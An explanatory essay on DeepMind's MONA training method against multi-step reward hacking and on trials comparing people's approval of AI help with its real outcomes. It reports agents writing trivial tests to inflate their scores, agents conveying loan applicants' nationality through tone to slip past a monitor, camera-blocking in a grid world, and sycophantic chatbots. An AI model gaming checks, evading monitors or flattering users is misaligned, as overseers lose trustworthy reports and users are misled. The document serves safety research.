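Process supervision also has a loophole. Most reinforcement learning methods credit an action with the rewards that come after it, and they can do the same with step ratings. The model then learns to take steps that look good and also set up a high score later, whether or not it deserves that score. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper at the 2025 machine learning conference ICML, describes a training method designed to close this loophole.

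### How MONA works

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Its target is *multi-step* reward hacking, where the agent needs at least two actions to get the undeserved score and neither would be enough alone. Training works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The overseer rates how useful the action is likely to be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it led to.
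3. The training method adds this rating to any immediate reward and adjusts the action using only that sum.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to choose each action to maximize the discounted sum of present and later rewards. Under MONA, it maximizes only

immediate reward + approval.

The training method is therefore short-sighted, and any foresight comes from the overseer. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer considers each step worthwhile.

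The approval can come from human scores, a hand-written rule, a reward model or an AI rater. Judging a single action can take a lot of work, even a whole research project. The agent may explain why its action is a good idea, although this gives it more opportunity to mislead the rater. But the approval must not depend on what happened after the agent acted, which rules out step ratings inferred from results.

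Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which is scored on passing those tests. A rater checks whether the tests are correct, but not whether they are thorough. The rating of the tests counts for a tenth as much as the program's score, as in one of the team's experiments. The other figures below are invented.

| Tests the agent writes | Rating of the tests | Later score of the program | Ordinary training credits the tests with | MONA credits the tests with |
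|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easier. MONA removes this incentive, but it would still favour trivial tests if the rater marked them higher. That could easily happen, since an agent makes fewer mistakes in simple tests than in complicated ones.

The team also proved a theorem about control incentives, using the causal diagrams described earlier. When an ordinary agent acts, it has a control incentive over every later state and reward. A MONA agent has this incentive only over the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, because no arrow in the MONA diagram leads from later events to anything that counts towards the current action's score. Since the incentive still covers approval, a MONA agent still gains by making an action look better than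 it is. The theorem rules out only the incentive to prepare a deception that benefits it later.

### Three experiments

In the first two experiments, the team trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. Ordinary training and MONA used identical ratings and rewards, so the only difference was whether rewards for the second step were also used to train the first step.

In the first task, the model wrote tests and then a program. Because it was already good at programming, the team told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for improvement. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. Asked for a program to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Across ten training runs of each kind, the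 ordinary agents scored higher on their own tests, but the MONA agents scored higher on thorough tests that the team had kept back.

In the second task, the agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only its own summary. An AI monitor penalized any reference to nationality. The team invented the applications so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 without using nationality and could reach 1 by using it.

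The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agents scored well above that. The monitor found almost nothing, because the ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, an ordinary agent praised the "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the team changed only her nationality, to English, the agent wrote that she had "very little disposable income". Swapping nationalities this way greatly lowered the ordinary agents' scores but did not change the MONA agents' scores.

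The monitor's penalty may not be why the agent hid what it was doing. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. The team suspects that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. If so, removing a monitor from training won't necessarily make a model's reasoning easier to read.

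The third task used a small grid world. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step it takes. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the designers expect the agent to push in only one. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. If the intended route takes 10 steps and blocking the camera takes 25, the intended route earns 0.9 and blocking the camera earns 1.75. The designers actually value the second box at −1, so by their preferences blocking the camera is worth −0.25.

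Here the team could vary the optimisation horizon. With accurate approval, an agent trained one step at a time pushed in one box, and agents blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. When the team added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but some intermediate horizons still gave good results without cheating. Training with MONA also stopped an agent that blocked the camera every time at the start of training. This shows that MONA can remove an existing habit as well as prevent a new one.

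These experiments demonstrate the mechanism well, but they don't show how often it would be useful. The team built each task so that cheating was possible and rewarded. The team also tried a task in which two agents bid in auctions, and expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude. The agents experimented with collusion but never settled on it, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent. In the grid world, the accurate approval came from a program that already had the intended solution, which real overseers seldom have.

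### When approval depends on results

The most informative experiment may be the one in which MONA failed. The team returned to the loan task and kept the one-step horizon, but changed where the approval came from. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model, had the copy decide on the loan, and used the score for that decision in place of a rater's judgment of the summary.

The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone. The frozen copy was already more likely to reject applicants with gloomy summaries, so the agent could raise its score by writing such summaries for applicants of the "wrong" nationality. It no longer had to coordinate with its own later decisions. Short-sighted training is therefore not enough to prevent this if the rating contains information about results.

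The dependence on results is a matter of degree. *MONA* lists six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| 1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | Excludes plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| 2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Excludes plans whose value the overseer can't see |
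| 3. A better predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the forecast | May predict a high score without revealing that it comes from cheating |
| 4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the score | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a trick unknowingly |
| 5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Prevents only tricks that depend on something the simulator leaves out |
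| 6. The overseer uses the full real results, as ordinary training would | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The team expects the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and used it for the summaries and tests in the main experiments. The failed loan experiment is an example of the fourth method, except that the frozen copy takes the overseer's place.

The third method, asking better forecasters, is riskier than it seems. Traders in a prediction market make money by predicting the score correctly, and have no reason to mention how the agent will get it. If they noticed the coded summaries, they would predict a high score for the loan decision. The overseer would then approve of the summary, and the agent would learn to write coded summaries even though nobody had looked at a result.

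### Learned approval

Overseers can't rate every action by hand, so in practice they would probably train a model to do it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in the grid world. One classifier estimates the probability that an action belongs to the intended behaviour, and another estimates the probability that it belongs to the camera trick. The approval is the first probability minus the second, so probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 give an approval of 0.5.

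| Training | Used the trick | Behaved as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The DeepMind team released the figures in the first two rows, and Heath checked them without training new agents. The last row comes from a single short run. The absence of cheating in that run is weak evidence for learned approval because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no chance to cheat. The agent's average true score was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 that an agent gets by wandering until its 50 steps run out.

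The 11.9% figure also doesn't show that learned approval works badly, because the run had roughly 1/650 as much training as the others, and longer training might have produced a competent agent or a cheating one. Another problem with applying this version elsewhere is that someone has to label examples of the trick before a classifier can recognise it, whereas the main attraction of MONA is that it should work against tricks nobody has noticed.

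### Ngo's arguments against short-sighted training

In 2020, before anyone had tested MONA, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that short-sighted training doesn't necessarily produce a short-sighted agent. A language model learns to predict one word at a time and still writes coherent paragraphs, so a model trained one action at a time could learn to pursue goals of its own over many actions.

*MONA* acknowledges that its method removes the reward for multi-step tricks but doesn't rule them out. A model may still attempt them because of a "character" it acquired in other training, or stumble on a trick whose every step happens to look good. The paper argues that finding a trick by accident is much less dangerous than having a training method search for one. That seems right as a comparison with ordinary training, but it isn't very reassuring if the model already has a bad goal.

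Ngo also doubted that rating actions is any safer than rating results. An overseer who approves of whatever seems likely to work can teach the agent to seek the same things a reward for results would, including extra power or resources, as in the earlier berry example. The reply, as for Christiano's agents, is that the overseer would have to approve every step of a dangerous plan.

This reply is stronger if the overseer's mistakes are independent. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps and the overseer has a 20% chance of wrongly approving each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten steps get through is about one in ten million. If the mistakes all come from one false belief about where the plan is heading, the chance is 20%. Ngo had the second case in mind, since an overseer who rates every action by the same forecast will repeat the same error. Smaller steps don't help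 much in that case, but a second overseer who forecasts differently might.

Overseers could avoid the burden of forecasting by watching the whole episode before rating each action. Ngo objected that this brings back the problem that short-sighted training was supposed to solve. If early actions trick the overseer into thinking that the final result is wonderful, the overseer will approve of those actions too. The same problem later appeared in the loan experiment with the frozen copy, which used an automatic score instead of the human overseer Ngo had imagined.

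### Whether the cost is too high

The other main objection is that MONA makes agents less capable. Ngo argued that people find it much easier to recognise a good result than to rate an unfamiliar action, especially if they want an agent that invents its own strategies. For example, an overseer of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have seen who won, but would probably have rated its famous move 37 poorly.

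Defenders reply that someone has to forecast the consequences in any case, because nobody can wait decades for feedback on one action, and that it is safer if the forecaster isn't the agent. They add that the overseer can have help, either from copies of the AI, as in Christiano's IDA, or from two AI systems arguing over whether an action is wise. Ngo replied that such a debate would go better if the judge could see later results.

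The DeepMind team also proved that MONA can do better than copying an expert. If the approval for each action equals what an expert would earn after it, the MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. Suppose a salesperson habitually phones new clients and earns 6 on average, but would earn 8 if she began with a written offer. An agent trained to imitate her would also phone and earn 6, while a MONA agent with accurate approval would send the offer and earn 8. If the approval reflects what the best possible agent would earn, MONA finds the best possible behaviour. These proofs assume extremely well-informed overseers, so they show only that the loss in performance from using MONA can be small.

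A MONA agent will almost always look worse on the developer's measure, since it isn't trying to maximize the total score. In the test-writing task this was misleading, because the agents with lower scores wrote better programs. The team knew this only because it had held back reliable tests. A company without such tests would see what looked like a worse product and would have to trust that the benefit was real.

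It could therefore be sensible to spend the money on monitoring instead, at least while developers can spot most cheating. But if they wait, they may see the failures without recognising the cause. For example, a coding agent might learn to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. Each later crash would look like an ordinary bug, and engineers would fix the bugs one by one. They would discover that the training was responsible only if they compared the agent with one trained differently.

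*MONA* recommended against using the method on the systems of early 2025 unless even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable. It advised developers to improve their monitoring first, but warned against using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary training. An agent that earns money by emailing malicious software might then learn to compress the code so that a scanner misses it, instead of learning to stop sending it, as the developers wanted.

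### Where MONA and hindsight simulation conflict

MONA and RLHS, the method that shows raters simulated outcomes, mostly address different problems, although they seem to be opposite solutions to the same one. RLHS is meant for outputs that deceive in a single step, such as the false claim about a television's resolution. MONA can't prevent that claim, because a shopper who believes it approves of it immediately. MONA is meant for tricks that take several steps, and the RLHS experiments didn't include any.

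The two sides disagree about whether the rater should see results at all, and both have evidence. They don't disagree about the optimisation horizon. How far ahead the training method looks is a separate choice from what the rater knows. RLHS changes only what the rater knows, so a developer could combine it with a one-step horizon.

| Output | Rating based on a prediction | Rating based on the result |
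|---|---|---|
| Chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K resolution | High, because the shopper believes it | Low, because the set doesn't have it |
| Loan summary conveys nationality through its tone | No higher than for a neutral summary | High, because the decision matches the records |

The difference is whether the harm is visible in the result. A shopper can see that the television is the wrong one, but a loan officer who looks only at the decisions will be impressed, because discriminatory decisions score well against the records. Hindsight therefore helps when a bad output produces a result the rater recognises as bad, and does damage when the result looks good for a reason the rater would reject.

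The two methods conflict when a task carries both risks. Suppose an assistant manages a small firm's suppliers for a year. It can mislead the owner in a single message, which hindsight might expose. It can also move costs into the following year, which makes the simulated annual accounts look excellent. Showing the owner those accounts discourages the false message but rewards the accounting trick, while hiding them does the reverse.

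The DeepMind team would hide the results and deal with single-step deception through *scalable oversight*, meaning methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. The team argues that this is the safer strategy for future systems with superhuman abilities. Hiding results looks like the wrong choice for a shopping assistant, because the possible tricks are limited, the shopper can check the product, and the trial with 200 people found large benefits from hindsight. The argument for hiding results is much stronger for an agent that acts over months and helps produce the records people use to judge it.

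One compromise, suggested earlier as a way to avoid outcome bias, is to use results to check the raters and not to score individual outputs. An auditor who compares the owner's ratings with the accounts can ask why the results were good or bad before anyone changes the ratings. An automatic score does not include this step. If the firm instead trained a new rater to predict the annual profit, the result would be close to the prediction market in the list of six, and the accounting trick would be rewarded again.

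## Trials with users: outputs people liked and how they turned out

If people often like AI help that does them no good, there is more reason to check their ratings against results. In the shopping trial covered earlier, people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings thought much less of it once they learned what they had bought. Other trials have tested AI help with programming, schoolwork and personal advice.

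### Developers who felt faster

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known of these trials. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

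The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. At that rate, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI takes 119 minutes with it. A developer who believes AI saved 20% would think the same task takes about 149 minutes without it.

The developers reported the working times themselves, so their own records contradicted their impression. They were critical of the AI's suggestions and accepted fewer than 44% of them. They also knew their work well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between expected and actual task times, with or without AI. But they never saw the same task done both ways, and each developer finished an average of eight or nine tasks with AI and seven without. If task lengths typically vary by a factor of two, a 19% difference is only about half the standard error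 of that comparison, too small for any one developer to notice.

That explains why the developers didn't notice the slowdown, but not why they thought AI had sped them up. They may have kept the opinion they started with. Experts had also expected a speedup, with economists predicting time savings of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for working faster.

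### METR's later evidence

The slowdown is no longer a good guide to current tools. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Effect of AI on task time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

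METR thinks the second trial probably underestimates the benefit of AI. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Developers' approval of the tools therefore distorted the measurement by keeping out many of the tasks where they expected AI to help most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

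METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Gains in speed and value can differ because AI encourages people to do quick jobs that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might build a dashboard in an hour instead of a day without learning much from it.

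Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, but the first trial, which studied different people, found a slowdown at that time. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of ten times or more. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

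METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimates AI's effect from how much code people produce instead of from their opinions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree, and Becker and colleagues had avoided counting code because AI can add lines without adding anything useful. But an eightfold increase could include a real gain even if much of the added code is padding. AI probably does speed up much of this work now, though people's own sense of the speedup remains a poor measure of it.

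### Practice grades and exam grades

A student can do well while using AI but learn less. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students access to one of two GPT-4 mathematics tutors, or to neither. GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had instructions meant to protect learning. The students later took an exam without AI.

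Compared with students who never had AI, students who practised with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Students who practised with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and largely avoided the harm on the exam. If students without AI averaged 40 out of 100 on both, the GPT Base group would average about 59 in practice and 33 on the exam, and the GPT Tutor group about 91 and roughly 40.

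Practice grades measure performance rather than opinion, but students and teachers see them at the time, and anyone judging GPT Base by them would have been pleased. A developer relying on practice grades would wrongly conclude that GPT Base is better than no AI, but would correctly choose GPT Tutor over GPT Base. Since training also works by comparing outputs with one another, a measure that is badly wrong about the value of AI help can still be useful for improving it.

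AI help can also produce learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports that, in a study of 274 people, those given mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given no help. Bastani and colleagues attribute the harm in their trial to students using GPT Base as a "crutch". If so, the design of the tutor matters more than whether it uses AI.

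### Flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from an online forum, whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the writer's behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. The table shows how endorsement affected average ratings on seven-point scales.

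| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the reply | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply claimed to be from a person or an AI | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

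Participants also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Participants in the second experiment trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much.

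It is less clear that flattery made anyone worse off. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, and did not follow the disputes to see whether an apology would have helped. They also did not establish who was at fault in the live chats, so some participants who refused to apologise may have been right. They compared the flattering AI with one that disapproved of the user, and had no neutral condition because readers often took "neutral" replies as agreement.

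Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral AI. Among their 1,099 participants, those flattered by the AI in one conversation about a conflict were no more likely to blame the other person afterward, and no less likely to consider that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues measured different things, but this result suggests that criticism from their non-flattering chatbot may account for part of the effect they found.

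The main trial assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day. People given the flattering AI found it more helpful and more understanding, and were more inclined to act on its advice. But they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). They didn't spend less time with other people, and flattery had no detectable effect on intellectual humility. The satisfaction measure was exploratory and the difference was small, so the result is a reason for concern but not strong evidence of lasting harm.

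In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose the flattering AI tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice.

### Liking, helpfulness and well-being

If people distinguish pleasant advice from good advice, asking them whether advice was good might bring their approval closer to its results. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make versions that sought or avoided a personal relationship with the user. The 2,028 participants, all British adults, each talked to one version every weekday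 for four weeks.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. These versions made people sadder when conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in future, but did not detectably improve their emotional or social health. People rated the two kinds of AI almost equally helpful throughout.

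Kirk and colleagues also varied the subject of conversation. People who discussed emotional matters liked the AI about 2 points more than people who discussed politics, but found it about 4 points less helpful, and their emotional health was slightly worse at the end. In both comparisons, ratings of helpfulness matched the effect on well-being better than ratings of liking did. Helpfulness ratings aren't always more reliable, because participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial also rated the flattering AI as more helpful.

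Following advice is a more demanding form of approval than rating it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it, and the rate was above 60% even for high-stakes suggestions. Yet their well-being was no better than the control group's. One conversation may be too little to change general well-being, even if the advice solved a particular problem.

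Approval and results did both favour personalised advice. People whose chatbots had access to their personal details followed the advice more often (77.7% compared with 73.6%) and reported higher well-being at the follow-up than people whose chatbots lacked those details.

Familiarity can complicate comparisons between AI assistants. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, gave 992 people relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. Their impressions of its competence and usefulness depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. A company that compares a new assistant with one that customers have used for a week may partly be measuring how accustomed they are to each.

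### When approval tracks results

Seeing consequences quickly helps people judge an output only if they can compare those consequences with something. The television shopper could check whether the set met the requirement. The developers knew at once how long a task had taken, but not how long it would have taken without AI. To estimate that when task lengths vary by a factor of two, a team would need roughly 130 tasks with AI and 130 without it for a 19% difference to reach twice its standard error. METR's first trial had about that many tasks. An individual developer usually can't collect that much data, though a company can.

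When consequences take a long time to appear, an early test can substitute for them if it measures what the user will eventually need. For example, a student who practises with AI could try one problem a day without it. This would reveal the loss of skill that practice with AI hides, well before the exam.

The consequences of an output are hardest to judge when the output changes the person judging them. If a chatbot persuades someone that they were right in an argument, they will probably still think the advice was good a month later, because they judge it by the belief it gave them. Asking for the rating later, as in hindsight feedback, doesn't solve this. A better measure would need a source the chatbot hasn't influenced, such as the other person in the argument.

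### Newer models and longer periods

Most of these trials used models that companies have since replaced. Better models should narrow some of the gaps between what people liked and how it turned out, but might widen others. If a new coding agent does make developers faster, their belief that it does becomes true. A better mathematics chatbot might do more harm than GPT Base, because a student who can get every answer has less reason to practise. There is little sign of this so far. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between shorter and longer studies, or between versions of ChatGPT, perhaps because the older versions could already do most of the tasks.

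The trials of personal advice lasted at most four weeks. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the relationship-seeking versions' advantage in engagement shrank by about 0.36 points per session and would have disappeared after about a dozen more sessions if the trend had continued. Attachment was still growing in the final week, and might later have faded or become a habit.

None of these trials tracked medical diagnoses or bank balances, where mistakes can take years to appear. They also provide little evidence about severe harm. Luettgau and colleagues blocked potentially harmful replies before participants could see them, as ethics requires, so evidence about the worst cases has to come mainly from assistants already in public use.

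## Correct outputs that people rejected

People also reject AI outputs that would have helped them. In the best-known example, experts doubted an AI's move in a board game but could not stop it.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional who had won 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to one of Lee's to press it toward the edge. The stone was on the fifth line from the edge, where players thought a shoulder hit gave away too much territory.

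*Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay written before the third game, describes the reaction to the move. Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, thought it was a transmission error. The essay's writer took it for a beginner's move. Lee left his chair and took more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes to reply. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

AlphaGo won, but a win doesn't prove that every move was good. DeepMind's founder, Hassabis (2026), calls move 37 decisive in *From games to biology and beyond*, because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. But the essay cites expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches after move 37, and Lee seemed to stumble near the end, when he was short of time. The American Go E-Journal reported that AlphaGo's own estimate favoured it from the middle of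 the game, while the professionals couldn't tell who was leading. At the time, no player was stronger than AlphaGo and able to settle the question.

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a separate and later Go program, would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move as AlphaGo.

This verdict is trustworthy largely because Go has exact scoring. Under the match rules, players count their stones and the points they surround, and White gets 7.5 points for moving second, so there is always a winner. Lee resigned, so nobody counted this game, but a program can play on from the position before move 37 many times, with and without the move, and count every result. The baseline is usually open to argument, but here it is a different move. KataGo learned from counts like these, not from anyone's opinion of good style. It can still be wrong,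 but its agreement is much better evidence than the commentators' first impression or the fact that AlphaGo won.

Other surprising moves have done less well. In *O Meien on AlphaGo*, players on a Go forum discussed move 15 of the same game, which startled professionals and which top players soon copied. Another program, Elf, rated it a minor error that cut the probability of winning by about 5 percentage points, and later versions of AlphaGo also rated it poorly if White replied correctly. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79 of the fourth game, which it lost. After dismissing AlphaGo's strange moves too quickly, experts could easily start to overrate them.

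### Algorithm aversion

The commentators had centuries of Go theory behind their doubts, but people also reject good machine advice when they have much less reason to trust themselves. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how real business students had ranked in their class, by percentile. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

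Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, others made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 from their own.

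So the model was the better choice, although it missed more than 80% of the time. Seeing it miss made people less willing to use it, but seeing their own forecasts miss, usually by more, didn't significantly reduce their willingness to use those. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even among these people, the aversion to the model was statistically significant in three of the four studies that tested it.

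Dietvorst and colleagues had found weaker results in some earlier studies, so they repeated an experiment about airline traffic with 1,036 people. The effect held, even though the model's errors were about half as large as the participants'. People who had seen the model at work were about equally confident in it and in the human forecaster, yet most of them chose the human.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), however, found that ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, which may explain much of the difference from earlier findings. But experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

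In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst's team found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. For an AI assistant, this suggests offering a draft that the user can edit instead of an answer they can only accept or reject. The edits may make the output a little worse, but that can do less harm than rejecting it.

### Doctors and correct diagnoses

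Medical experiments show that good AI advice can have little effect on doctors' final decisions. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 doctors diagnosed patients from written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors with only their usual resources. GPT-4 on its own, with prompts from the researchers, scored 92%.

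The doctors' rejection of correct outputs explains only part of that gap. They also had to decide what to ask, and a doctor who typed a vague question might never have seen the right diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by showing radiologists an AI's predictions directly. The predictions still didn't improve accuracy on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight compared with their own readings.

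Everett and colleagues (2025) had more success in a study of 70 clinicians. Their AI system assessed each case independently, then described where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician. The clinicians' accuracy was 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they saw the AI's assessment after making their own, and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone scored 90%, but the difference between its score and that of the clinicians who used it could be due to chance. Showing clinicians where the AI disagrees with them seems to make them more likely to reconsider.

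In a trial that Bean and colleagues published in 2026, language models given the full description of an illness named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The trial also tested 1,298 members of the public. Those who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than those without them. Some had left out important symptoms, but others saw a relevant condition in the conversation and didn't include it in their answer.

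### The selective labels problem

The correct answers were known in all these experiments. Outside an experiment, a rejected output usually has no consequences to examine, so outcome records cover only accepted outputs. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the *selective labels problem* in 2017. For example, if an AI flags a possible cancer but the doctor dismisses it and orders no biopsy, the correct diagnosis may never be recorded.

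For example, a manufacturer's AI assistant might recommend 1,000 suppliers, of which a manager accepts 600 and rejects 400. The company cannot see the middle column below.

| | Accepted | Refused | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good supplier | 540 | 260 | 800 |
| Bad supplier | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Share good | 90% | 65% | 80% |

The records show that 90% of the recommendations were good, but the true figure is 80%. If the company trusts the records and lets the assistant choose suppliers alone, the failure rate will be double what it expects. The records also can't show whether the manager refuses too much. They would be the same if all 400 refused suppliers were bad, which would make the assistant right only 54% of the time, or if all were good, which would make it right 94% of the time.

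More data of the same kind won't help, because a model trained on these records would learn only which suppliers do well among those the manager accepts. If the manager accepts unfamiliar firms only after a reassuring phone call that nobody writes down, the model will overestimate how safe unfamiliar firms are.

### Ways to learn about refused outputs

*Random acceptance* is the most direct remedy. The company could accept a random tenth (40) of the recommendations the manager wants to refuse. About 26 of them would be good, which gives an estimate of 65% for the whole group, with a standard error of about 7.5 points. Combining this with the record of accepted suppliers lowers the overall estimate to the correct 80%.

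The experiment adds about 14 bad suppliers along with 26 good ones, so it pays for itself if a bad supplier costs less than 1.86 times what a good one brings in (26/14). In that case, the manager should also have accepted more suppliers, at least if the company can't tell the good ones from the bad. Above that ratio, refusing all 400 was sensible even though 260 were good. Random acceptance therefore does the least harm where refusals are most likely to be mistakes, and it is unacceptable where one error could kill someone.

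Another approach is to *compare lenient and strict deciders*. Suppose the company randomly assigns 1,000 recommendations to each of two managers. The strict one accepts 600, of which 60 are bad, and the lenient one accepts 800, of which 100 are bad. If the lenient manager accepts everything the strict one would, the extra 200 include 40 bad suppliers, so 80% are good. The company has learned something about the strict manager's refusals without forcing either manager to accept a recommendation.

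The same data can test an algorithm against the strict manager. The algorithm ranks the lenient manager's 800 suppliers by risk and drops the riskiest 200. If only 30 of the remaining 600 are bad, the algorithm has beaten the strict manager, who also accepted 600 but got 60 bad ones. Every outcome in this comparison is known. But the method gives no information about the 200 suppliers that even the lenient manager refused.

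*Off-policy estimation* uses old records to estimate how a different policy would have performed. A common version weights each accepted output by one divided by its probability of acceptance, so that it also stands in for similar outputs that people refused. Suppose the assistant recommended 500 familiar suppliers, of which the manager accepted 90%, and 500 unfamiliar ones, of which she accepted 30%. Of the accepted suppliers, 430 familiar and 110 unfamiliar ones were good. The estimate is

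(430 / 0.9 + 110 / 0.3) / 1,000 = 84%.

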